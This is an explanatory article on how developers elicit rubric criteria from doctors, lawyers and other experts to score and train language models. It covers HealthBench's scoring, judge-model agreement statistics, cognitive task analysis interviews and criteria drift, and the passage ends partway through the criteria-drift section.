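# Eliciting Criteria from Domain Experts for Judging AI Outputs

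## How expert-written rubrics are used to judge and train models

A rubric is a set of written criteria and the points, levels or rules that turn them into a verdict. Each criterion states one thing an output should or should not do, and a grader marks it as met or not met, or scores it. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, adopted rubrics, first to evaluate what the models write and then to train them. In medicine, law and finance, developers usually recruit practitioners to supply the criteria. Elicitation is any procedure for putting an expert's standards into a form that others can use.

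### Work without an answer key

A multiple-choice exam is easy to mark because the right answers are fixed in advance. Answers in mathematics and programming are similarly easy to mark, since a computer can compare a final number or run the code. Medical advice is harder to mark because two good replies to a worried patient may differ in length, order and emphasis and have hardly a sentence in common, while a dangerous reply may differ from a good one by a single clause. Doctors often answer questions that have no predefined options, as *Large Language Models in Medicine* points out, yet most medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are closed-ended.

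Legal and financial work is similar. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 questions from 182 professionals. Many involve a decision, such as whether to litigate or arbitrate, or which market to launch in. The right advice depends on the facts and the jurisdiction, and a competent lawyer may reach it in more than one way.

An expert can judge a few dozen outputs well enough by reading each one, but this becomes impractical for thousands. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. They had 3,474 overviews to mark against a total of 41,180 physician-written criteria, and they judged marking by hand "not feasible". At one minute per criterion, it would have taken a clinician nearly 700 hours for one version of one product. Asking ordinary users which of two answers they prefer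 is cheaper, but Akyürek and colleagues object that such votes are coarse, noisy and not grounded in expertise.

Experts now usually write the rubric once, and a language model, called a judge model, applies it to another model's outputs as often as needed.

### How OpenAI built HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the closest thing medicine has to a standard example. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user's message that the tested model must answer, and 48,562 criteria for marking the answers. Liu and Liu (2025), who catalogued its contents in *Dissecting HealthBench*, report that 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries developed the criteria. Few of the conversations took place between a real patient and a chatbot. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, they came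 from synthetic generation and from human adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke a model into mistakes. Liu and Liu count this as a limitation because invented patients may lack the idiomatic phrasing and sudden changes of topic of real ones.

Each conversation has its own rubric, with a median of 11 criteria according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a comparable benchmark in Chinese. Every criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In samples that Agnoli and colleagues print, a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. Roughly 30% of the criteria they used describe content to avoid.

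HealthBench also has a much smaller set of 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across many conversations. One checks whether a reply to an emergency refers the user to care with suitable urgency, and another checks whether a reply is free of factual error. OpenAI labels this part of the benchmark "Validated by 2+ Physicians" in a chart of its own models' results. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations have at least one positive consensus criterion. The case-specific criteria were harder to meet in Agnoli and colleagues' test. On accuracy and completeness, Google's overviews met 91% of the consensus criteria but only 43% of those that a physician had written for the particular question.

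OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 cases in which clinicians are the users, again with a physician-developed rubric for each. Zheng and colleagues put the time needed to write one case of this kind, including its rubric, at 8 to 16 physician-hours, plus another 2 to 4 for a second physician's review.

Part of the work is drafting criteria that a machine can apply. Akyürek and colleagues told their experts that a criterion must test exactly one thing, be answerable as true or false, and contain all the information a grader needs. No two criteria should penalise the same mistake, and the set should cover everything a perfect response would contain. This last requirement is the hardest, and experts cannot meet it just by following drafting rules.

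### Turning criteria into a score

The scoring rule adds the points of every criterion that the output meets, negative ones included, and divides by the sum of the positive points alone:

score = (points of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

A reply that meets every positive criterion and no negative one therefore scores 1. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. The case is invented, but Liu and Liu found that ibuprofen is the drug mentioned most often in HealthBench and that warfarin is tied for fifth. A short rubric for her question, with two replies marked against it, might look like this.

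| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the bleeding risk | +8 | met | met |
| Says to ask the prescriber or pharmacist | +5 | not met | not met |
| Names a usual alternative, such as paracetamol | +3 | met | met |
| Calls the combination safe | −10 | not met | met |
| Score | | 11/16 = 0.69 | 1/16 = 0.06 |

The positive points total 16. Reply A earns 11 for warning of bleeding and suggesting paracetamol. Reply B does the same but adds that a couple of ibuprofen tablets are still safe, and the penalty for that claim reduces its score to 1.

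Zheng and colleagues call this way of scoring compensatory, because points gained in one place make up for points lost in another. A reply that meets all three positive criteria but also calls the combination safe gets 6/16, or 0.38. A reply that says only "ask your pharmacist" gets 5/16, or 0.31, and ranks lower, although only the first reply could put the patient in hospital. Zheng and colleagues' own benchmark gives no credit until a reply meets ten of its thirty criteria. But those criteria have equal weight, so a dangerous error may lower the score no more than a missing minor detail, and they concede that equal weights do not capture clinical severity.

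Scores can also be negative. A reply that says only "yes, that is safe" gets −10/16, or −0.63. Akyürek and colleagues keep such a score and only prevent a model's average from dropping below zero, as do Agnoli and colleagues. The code that Ravichandran and colleagues print raises each negative score to zero before averaging. If a model gives this reply and reply A, its average is 0.03 under the first method and 0.34 under the second, so two published averages are comparable only if they use the same method.

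A real case in Ravichandran and colleagues' paper, a test of their company's own clinical assistant, scores below zero for a different reason. The user describes a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user at once to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor, and it deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant earned only the 7 points for fluids and took the 10-point deduction, so it scored −3 out of 25. Its failure to tell the user to get help counted twice, once as points not earned and once as a penalty. Akyürek and colleagues' rule against overlapping criteria should prevent this double counting.

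*GAPS* (2025), which proposes generating criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, argues that people set the weights in HealthBench without a transparent rationale for placing one element above another. Akyürek and colleagues leave less room for arbitrary weights by having the expert first choose a severity level, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number of points within that level's range. The expert's remaining choices can still affect the scores, some far more than others. If the bleeding warning in the ibuprofen rubric were worth 6 points instead of 8, reply A's score would fall only from 0.69 to 0.64. If the penalty were 5 points instead of 10, reply B's score would rise from 0.06 to 0.38.

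### The judge model and the reward signal

Agnoli and colleagues followed HealthBench's procedure for applying the criteria. For each pair of overview and criterion, they sent GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, a separate request containing the user's question, the overview and the criterion. The model returned a verdict of met or not met, and they calculated the scores from these verdicts arithmetically. Zheng and colleagues have their judge add a short reason for each verdict, and they count any unreadable verdict as "not met".

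In principle, this lets a judge model rely on the physician's medical knowledge. To apply the fourth criterion of the ibuprofen rubric, the model only has to recognise a sentence that calls the combination safe; it doesn't have to know that the combination is dangerous. A broad criterion such as "contains no factual error" requires the judge to answer the medical question itself. Agnoli and colleagues found that 93.4% of the overviews marked against that criterion passed. Yet where physicians had named a particular false or harmful claim in advance, 22.2% of overviews made at least one such claim, and so did 28% of those that had passed the general check. One of the claims physicians had listed was advice to monitor blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

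Length can also raise scores, because most criteria reward including some piece of content and a longer reply has more chances to include it. For this reason, *InclusionMed* reports a length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional. The correlation between length and score was only 0.14 in Agnoli and colleagues' data, so the effect seems modest for short texts of fairly uniform length.

The same score can serve as a reward signal, the number that training pushes a model to increase. The model writes several replies to one question, the judge model scores them, and training adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Chen and colleagues link the interest in rubrics to the success of automatically checked rewards in mathematics and coding, which had no equivalent for open-ended work. With the ibuprofen rubric, reply A would receive a reward 10/16 of a point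 higher than reply B, and nothing the rubric omits would affect either reward.

### What experts know and cannot say

All of this depends on already having the criteria. Getting them from experts is hard because experts cannot state all they know and do not agree with one another.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in judging or acting but cannot easily put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea famous in the 1960s, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can recognise a friend on the telephone from a single "hello", but hardly anyone could write instructions that would let a stranger do the same.

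Professional judgement seems to rely a good deal on criteria that experts might not think to list. Imagine a pharmacist who dislikes reply A as soon as she reads it. She realises only on reflection that this is because the warning about bleeding comes at the very end, after three paragraphs on back exercises, where a patient in pain may never reach it. None of the four criteria concerns order, so a judge model using her list would not mark the reply down for this. She would have endorsed such a criterion if someone had proposed it, but she might never have listed it unprompted.

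Experts may also make the opposite mistake and write down more than they practise. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases in their benchmark, and a separate group of physicians marked those answers against the 30 criteria for each case. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, about a third. It is unclear from this average alone whether the respondents were brief or short of time, or whether criteria written at a desk include much that a working doctor rightly leaves out.

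### Disagreement and how to measure it

The other difficulty is that experts disagree, as HealthBench begins to show. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that when two or more physicians marked the same reply against the same consensus criterion, they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. These physicians were given the criterion. They could also have differed over which criteria to write and how many points to give each.

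Researchers express such results as inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different people score the same items, usually corrected for agreement expected by chance. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives the example of two obstetricians who each classify 20 heart-rate traces of unborn babies as normal or abnormal. Both call the same 6 abnormal and the same 11 normal, so they agree on 17 of 20, or 85%.

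Some of that agreement would have come about by luck. Cohen's kappa removes it by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two people who hand out their verdicts at random, each at his or her own usual rate:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The first obstetrician calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the second 45%. At those rates, random verdicts would agree on "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 and on "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, for a total of 0.52. With an observed agreement of 0.85, kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

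Correcting for chance agreement lowers the score most when nearly every item gets the same verdict. Agnoli and colleagues compared an automated scorer with human coders on whether health websites presented themselves as a supplement to a doctor. The two agreed on 86% of pages, but kappa was only 0.26, because most pages passed and chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* includes a more extreme case, an item with 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.027. Rubric data are also prone to this imbalance. HealthBench's physicians marked criteria as "met" 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of items. High percentage agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that experts agree, and a low kappa on a criterion with lopsided verdicts doesn't reliably show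 that they disagree.

Cohen's kappa suits two raters and fixed categories. For numerical scores, such as marks out of ten, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters or noise. If one physician always marks two points lower than another, "consistency" versions of the measure ignore the gap, while "absolute agreement" versions give a lower value because of it. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, since a consistency value higher than the absolute agreement value reveals a systematic difference between raters. The gap would do little harm when ranking models, but it could decide whether a model reaches a pass mark. By a common guideline, given in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity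 physical function*, values below 0.5 are poor, those from 0.75 to 0.9 are good, and those above 0.9 are excellent.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most general of these measures. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and, as *K-Alpha Calculator* explains, accounts for how far apart two ratings are, so on a numerical scale 2 and 9 count as a larger disagreement than 8 and 9. It also works when some ratings are missing, which is useful with expert panels because their members seldom all read every output. In HealthBench, for example, between two and five physicians marked each item. Its weakness, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, is that it does not separate a rater's consistent bias from random variation.

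Researchers test judge models in a similar way. HealthBench uses macro-F1, which averages two graders' agreement on the verdict "met" and their agreement on "not met". For the two obstetricians, these are 0.80 and 0.88, giving a macro-F1 of 0.84. On a sample of 3,000 physician-graded items, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, compared with 0.681 among the physicians. Akyürek and colleagues had experts and judge models mark replies to 101 legal and financial tasks. The average kappa was 0.605 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, and 0.589 between experts.

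On this evidence, a judge model applies a criterion about as faithfully as a second expert would. That is a real achievement, but the standard is not high, because experts sometimes disagree and no judge can agree with both sides. The medical result is also limited, because the physicians' verdicts in HealthBench concern only the 34 consensus criteria, whereas 85% of the criteria that GPT-4.1 applied to Google's overviews were each specific to a single conversation. Akyürek and colleagues' test covered case-specific criteria, so it is better support for using judge models this way. They also had independent experts review the criteria, and the reviewers accepted 93.9% as justified. But a lawyer who accepts a colleague's criterion might not have thought of it herself or given it the same number of points.

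## Cognitive task analysis, or interviewing experts about real cases

Suppose a team writing a rubric asks a pharmacist what makes a good answer to a question about medicines. She would probably say that it should be accurate, clear and safe, and that it should tell the patient when to see a doctor. These criteria are all true, but they are so broad that they leave the judge model to work out the medical facts itself, as HealthBench's general check for factual errors did. The question is also hard to answer well because she has to sum up thousands of conversations at once, so she is likely to fall back on what a textbook would say.

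People's accounts of their own judgements may also be unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the pair on the far right as the best almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a judgement often name whatever cause seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

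A pharmacist has better grounds for her opinions than a shopper choosing between identical stockings, so the experiment shows that a confident explanation can be wrong, not that her reasons are false. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can report what they were attending to, and cognitive task analysis relies heavily on such reports. This family of methods uses interviews and observation to uncover the cues, decisions and reasoning behind skilled work. The interviewer first asks what the expert saw and did in a particular case, and asks about general standards later.

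### How much experts leave out

Yates, Feldon and Clark estimate in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* that experts omit about 70% of the decisions in a complex task when they describe it. Two small studies of surgeons show the kind of evidence behind such estimates.

Richard Clark also co-authored the earlier paper, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008). The team filmed three colorectal surgeons, each teaching a colonoscopy (an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera) to a junior doctor. They told the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure again from memory, and an investigator who had watched the recordings interviewed them in detail. The team used the interviews to compile a list of 26 steps and a list of decisions (the paper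 gives their number as both 14 and 16), then counted how much of each list the surgeons had mentioned while teaching.

| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

On average, the surgeons left out 65% of the decisions. The list included how hard a surgeon can push without causing harm, which a learner would presumably need to know.

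*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. Three surgeons taught it on film, and the researchers interviewed three others as part of compiling a reference list of 46 items. The teachers omitted 71% of the items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, although the list contained only five decisions. In their own interviews, the teachers described 44% of the list on average without prompting and 66% with prompting. Since a third of the list was still missing, a single expert is not enough, even with a good interviewer.

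Both studies took place at the University of Southern California, with three teachers each. In the colonoscopy study, the reference list came from the same three surgeons and a single analyst, so "omitted" means absent from the teaching but present in the interviews. If the interviews encouraged surgeons to add steps they rarely use, the omission rate would rise. Surgery also depends on practised movements, which are especially hard to describe, so a doctor judging a written reply may leave out less. The evidence supports the claim that experts omit a good deal without meaning to, but it doesn't justify applying the 70% figure to rubrics.

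### The critical decision method

The best-known technique starts from one difficult incident. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, divide the interview into four passes over the same story. The expert first chooses an incident in which she made the decisions herself and her actions affected the outcome. In a hospital study they describe, senior doctors each recalled a referral to intensive care over which the medical specialties had disagreed. The expert then tells the story from start to finish, and the interviewer interrupts only if she drifts off the subject.

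The interviewer then tells the story back and invites corrections. Together, the interviewer and expert build a timeline and mark its turning points. Researchers interviewing emergency commanders asked which scenes a Hollywood film of the incident would need.

On the third pass, the interviewer stops at each turning point and asks the expert what cues she was looking at, which piece of information mattered most, and how she knew she could trust it. The interviewer also asks what other options she considered and why she decided against them. On the last pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what a novice would have done in her place and what she would do differently now. These are especially useful for a rubric, because a mistake that a novice would make can become a negative criterion, and a change of circumstances can show where a criterion stops applying.

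The interview produces a detailed account of one case, and an analyst still has to extract the cues and decisions from it, which takes time. The study of emergency commanders produced more than 51 hours of interviews with 31 people. The method also favours unusual cases, because experts choose incidents that tested them. A pharmacist who describes a near-fatal bleed may never mention that she avoids the word "anticoagulant" with patients, although that habit may matter in far more conversations.

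### Applied cognitive task analysis

Critical decision interviews take considerable practice. The US Navy wanted a method its instructors could use, and in 1998 Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published a simpler set of techniques called applied cognitive task analysis. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes its three parts, which interviewers can use together or separately.

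The task diagram takes 20 minutes or less. The expert breaks a task into three to six steps and says which of them require difficult thinking. A pharmacist might divide answering a patient's question into finding out what the patient takes, assessing the risk, choosing the advice and wording it. She might mark the first step as the hardest because patients leave things out. The interviewer uses the diagram to decide where to spend the remaining time. It contains almost no usable criteria, and it can mislead if the expert no longer notices that a step is difficult.

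The knowledge audit collects many short examples instead of one long story. Its questions come from research on what distinguishes experts from novices. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) provides a template with questions about noticing what others missed, improvising, and getting more done with less effort. Another question asks about times when the expert's judgement conflicted with the data or equipment. For each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and why a less experienced person would struggle. The answers go straight into a table, which saves much of the analysis. Militello encourages interviewers to adapt the questions to the field, so a rubric team might ask about a chatbot reply that looked right but was wrong. Short examples often leave out the circumstances that made the expert's action sensible, so a rule drawn from them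 may be too general.

In the simulation interview, the interviewer supplies the case. The expert works through it and then names the main judgements she made. For each one, she explains how she understood the situation, which cues she used, what she did or considered doing, and where a novice would go wrong. The case can be plain text, such as a patient's message to a chatbot. Several experts can work on the same message, which makes their answers easy to compare. But the experts can reveal only the knowledge they need for that case. If the message reads like an exam question, the interviewer will not learn how a pharmacist deals with a patient who rambles or is too embarrassed to mention a symptom.

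Militello tested whether beginners could use these techniques. After a six-hour workshop, 12 graduate students interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Subject experts and psychologists rated the resulting materials, and Militello reports that the students had obtained accurate and relevant information about how their interviewees think. A rubric team could probably learn the techniques without hiring a specialist, although the ratings did not measure how much the students had missed.

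### Thinking aloud

An expert can also report her thoughts while she works, instead of relying on memory. For *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* (2015), Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recorded 20 experienced endoscopists during live procedures at three Australian hospitals. They asked the doctors to say aloud their goals, expectations and strategies, and the cues they were using. Nine of the doctors later watched their recordings with an interviewer, who asked them to expand on what they had said.

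The transcripts contain many cues that a general description of the procedure would probably omit. One doctor knew he had reached the bend near the liver because a blue tinge showed through the bowel wall. Another realised the instrument had formed a loop when the on-screen picture stopped moving in step with his hand. Others described what a loop feels like when it straightens, or how mucus reveals a flat growth that is otherwise hard to see.

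Thinking aloud works less well for whatever an expert does automatically. The three surgeons in the colonoscopy teaching study left out 65% of the decisions while thinking aloud, though all were known as outstanding teachers. Reading a chatbot's reply leaves more attention for talking than performing a colonoscopy does, so a physician who comments on a reply as she reads it may do better. She can still feel that something is wrong before she can say what it is. If the session is recorded, an interviewer can return to the sentence where she paused.

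### From an interview answer to a criterion

Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the visible floors of a building. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, she expected aircraft to stay on the ground until after lunch. Her cue was the number of visible floors, and her decision rule linked that number to take-off time. Hoffman notes that official procedures would be unlikely to include such a rule, however well it worked.

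The same steps can lead to a criterion for judging answers to the patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen. In this invented interview, the pharmacist recalls the last time a customer asked her this question.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Answer | "I asked if she'd had any yet. People often ask me after they've already started taking it." |
| Cue | The patient does not say whether she has taken ibuprofen |
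| Decision rule | If she does not say, find out; if she has taken some, check for signs of bleeding |
| Criterion | Says what to do if the patient has already taken ibuprofen |

Unlike the pharmacist, a model that gets only one reply can't ask a question and wait for the answer, so the criterion requires it to cover the possibility in advance. Each criterion should test one thing, so the second half of the rule needs its own, perhaps "names a sign of serious bleeding, such as black stools, that needs urgent care". The interviewer would also ask what the pharmacist would do if the customer had taken one tablet a week ago. Her answer might restrict the criterion to recent use.

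The original four-line rubric did not cover this. If the criterion about ibuprofen already taken is worth 4 points and reply A does not meet it, the reply's score falls from 11 out of 16 (0.69) to 11 out of 20 (0.55).

However, an analyst makes choices at every stage. Another analyst might have taken the same answer to mean that a good reply asks questions before giving any advice, which would penalise different replies. It is sensible to show the pharmacist the final wording of the criterion and ask whether she would want a model to lose points for failing it. A wider panel can then vote on the criterion.

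### Assessment tools in surgery and endoscopy

Surgeons have used expert interviews for years to build forms for rating one another's work. Zupanc and colleagues describe a project in which researchers interviewed seven trainers in keyhole bowel surgery, asked 15 experts to rate the resulting categories, and ended with 26 characteristics of competent performance. In another project, researchers interviewed 27 surgeons about critical incidents and listed 150 non-technical skills, which they reduced to 14 elements in five categories, presumably spending most of their effort on merging and discarding.

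Zupanc and colleagues' colonoscopy framework has 27 components in six categories, including situation awareness, clinical reasoning and handling of the instrument. They intended it mainly for designing training and checking trainees' progress. Six experts reviewed the draft and added two components, awareness of anatomical constraints and of whether the equipment was working properly. They changed little else. This suggests that the recordings of the 20 doctors had captured most of the relevant components, though reviewers given a finished draft may also struggle to think of what is missing.

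Expert panels produced earlier colonoscopy checklists without interviews about real procedures. Zupanc and colleagues object that these checklists focus on visible results and neglect the knowledge behind them. The objection is weaker for AI outputs, where a judge model can mark only what appears in the text. The underlying knowledge still helps a rubric writer, because it suggests visible features that nobody had thought to list.

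*Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (Campioni-Norman, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest and most elaborate procedure. It combines the methods of two professional societies, the European Association of Endoscopic Surgeons and the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons. Two to four experts first watch videos of an operation and divide it into phases and steps. These form the outline for the cognitive task analysis, a series of interviews over three to six months, usually with more than 15 experts. At each step, interviewers ask for examples of good and bad performance, errors the experts have made or seen, and anything missing from the outline. They also ask which step matters most to the patient's outcome. The interviews can continue until new ones stop adding information.

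Two researchers then organise the answers by theme, a panel votes on the steps, and a larger group of surgeons rates the importance of each step and error in a questionnaire. An earlier project recruited nearly 200 surgeons for a similar questionnaire. The finished form scores each area of competence from one to four and describes the behaviour that earns each score. Before the form is used, five to seven people, including experts who took no part in the earlier stages, try it on photographs or videos and think aloud as they score. This last check would be easy to apply to AI outputs, and it can reveal that two raters understand the same wording differently.

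All these stages, from the literature search to the trial of the form, would take an estimated 16 to 20 months in total for one operation. Campioni-Norman and colleagues acknowledge the demands on time and expertise. They have not yet tried the joint framework, although each society has built tools with its own earlier version, and they plan to start with keyhole repair of groin hernias. Hernia repair will probably change little enough between 2026 and 2028 for the form to remain useful. Language models change much faster, but what patients need from an answer about warfarin does not, so criteria about patients' needs should last longer than criteria about a particular model's behavior.

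### Amazon's interviews with learning designers

Amazon has tried a quicker version on AI outputs. In *Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment*, Choma, Sankaranarayanan and Cherukuri describe a 2025 project to evaluate a model that writes workplace training material. They interviewed learning designers and analysed the designers' comments on earlier outputs to produce a list of qualities, such as realistic scenarios and a manageable amount of information. For each quality, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a definition, a scoring scale, standards for checking the result and examples of different levels, and it then served as the judge.

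Choma and colleagues do not call their interviews cognitive task analysis, and their output shows some of the difference. The model turned one quality, that scenarios should feel realistic and relevant, into a metric that gives 40% of the weight to workplace realism, 30% to accurate processes, and 30% to plausibility and suitability for the learner. Under its guidelines, the judge must confirm that scenarios show "authentic problem-solving approaches". To do this, the judge has to know what is authentic at Amazon. The designers had that knowledge, and the metric was supposed to supply it. The metric is longer and more orderly than the original statement, but much of it is no easier to check.

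The first test used 13 samples of training material and 60 expert ratings. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It was 0.31 between the experts' scores and the judge's, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.37. Yet one version of the intraclass correlation reached 0.94, which would count as excellent under the usual guideline.

Both figures can be right, but they cannot describe the same comparison. The reported significance level for the Pearson correlation (p = 0.0163) is what 60 pairs of scores would give, so Choma and colleagues evidently paired each expert rating with the judge's score for the same sample. With two sets of scores, the consistency version of the intraclass correlation for a single score cannot be higher than the Pearson correlation. There is also a version that measures the reliability of an average over several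 raters. If the raters' scores are equally spread out, it follows this formula, where k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between them:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With two raters and a correlation of 0.31, the result is 0.62 ÷ 1.31, or 0.47. This is still only half of 0.94.

The simplest explanation is that the high figure covers fewer qualities. Choma and colleagues say that it applies to "certain metrics", without naming them, so the judge may have matched the experts well on those and poorly on the rest. The calculation may also have included the experts' agreement with one another. If five experts' scores correlated at 0.90 with each other but at only 0.31 with the judge's, the average correlation across the ten pairs of experts and five expert-judge pairs would be 0.70. The formula would then give a reliability of 0.93, even though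 the judge agreed poorly with the experts. Choma and colleagues do not specify which version of the calculation they used, so we cannot tell which explanation is correct.

The lower correlation matters more to anyone who wants to replace an expert with the judge. Squaring it shows that the judge's scores account for about a tenth of the variation in the experts' ratings. Some of the shortfall could come from disagreement among the experts, which Choma and colleagues, unlike Akyürek and colleagues, do not report. The Amazon figures also come from the first round, before the planned revision of the metrics. They don't show whether the interviews missed something, the model wrote poor metrics from good interviews, or the judge applied good metrics badly.

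### Cost, memory and invented reasons

The most obvious objection to cognitive task analysis is the time it takes. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for every hour of expertise that a trained analyst captures, and they needed about 30 hours for their own three surgeons. At 30 hours each, HealthBench's 5,000 rubrics would take 150,000 hours. Militello's shorter techniques take less time, but analyzing every conversation separately would still be impractical. It makes more sense to interview experts about a type of case, such as questions about drug interactions, and reuse the criteria wherever they apply. The two criteria from the pharmacist's interview would suit many drugs besides ibuprofen with small changes.

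Another objection is that an expert who knows how an incident ended may remember the warning signs as clearer than they were. Brown and colleagues reply that the expert can correct the story when the interviewer tells it back to her. Militello cites research in which people described the same incident consistently three and five months after the first interview. This shows that the accounts are stable, but they may still be inaccurate, because people can settle on one version of a story and repeat it. The simulation interview deals with the problem more directly because the expert makes her judgements without knowing how the case will end.

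The interviewer can also shape the answers. Brown and colleagues recommend that interviewers learn enough about the field to be almost experts. This helps them follow the story but also gives them opinions about it. Asking a pharmacist whether she considered phoning the prescriber may give her the idea. Some researchers have two people code the transcripts independently and measure their agreement, which Sullivan and colleagues could not do because they had only one analyst. Even high agreement would not reveal a leading question, because both coders read the same transcript. A better check is to have different interviewers question different experts about the same case, then see which criteria come up in both sets of interviews.

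Nisbett and Wilson raise the hardest objection to answer, that experts may sincerely give reasons that had no effect on their judgement. Brown and colleagues accept that people may invent reasons to justify a decision after the fact. They reply that cognitive task analysis was never meant to recover an exact record of what happened, and that how much the truth of an account matters depends on the researcher's philosophical position. This may satisfy researchers who study how managers think about their work, but it is not enough for a rubric, which will be used to score outputs the expert has never seen.

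The objection is only partly relevant for that purpose. If the pharmacist invents a reason but still believes on reflection that good replies should satisfy it, the criterion may be worth having. A rubric can legitimately hold models to standards that experts endorse but do not always follow. But if a team presents the rubric as a substitute for the expert's own verdicts, scoring by an invented reason may reward replies that she would reject. The team can test for this by applying the criterion to outputs she has already judged. It can also infer her standards statistically from those judgements. A mismatch does not prove that she invented the reason, because her criteria may also change as she reads more outputs.

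### Whether the interviews lead to better rubrics

The best evidence that cognitive task analysis is useful comes from training. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies, which found an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations for training that used it. On a normal distribution, that would place the average trainee ahead of about 80% of the comparison group. But Feldon, a co-author of the meta-analysis, and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that in earlier studies, the trainees who received content from cognitive task analysis also received differently designed lessons. The design may therefore explain some of the better results.

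No published experiment seems to compare rubrics for AI outputs made with and without cognitive task analysis, though one would not be difficult to run. Researchers could randomly split a group of pharmacists, ask half to write criteria directly, and interview the other half about real cases. Both halves would get the same total hours, including the analysts' time. A judge model would then apply each rubric to new replies, and a separate group of pharmacists would judge the same replies without a rubric. If the interviews are worth the time, the model should agree more closely with these pharmacists and identify more of the dangerous replies when it uses the interview-based rubric.

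## Writing criteria while reading model outputs

Experts can state some criteria in an interview before seeing a model's answer, but they think of others only when an output violates them. The pharmacist in the ibuprofen example had no criterion about order until she read a reply that left the bleeding warning to the end. Many teams therefore ask people to write or revise criteria while reading outputs. This makes the task easier, but it also lets the outputs influence the criteria used to judge them.

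### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Who Validates the Validators?* They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a model's outputs automatically. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several versions of a check for each one, either as code or as instructions for a judge model. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the version that best matches the user's marks.

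Nine people who build products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. Most worked with outputs from a model that had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. The participants needed to know what a good output looked like to mark them, but they worked that out largely by marking. Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22 and the resulting change in people's criteria "criteria drift".

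Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not foreseen. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to pass those in which most entities were proper nouns.

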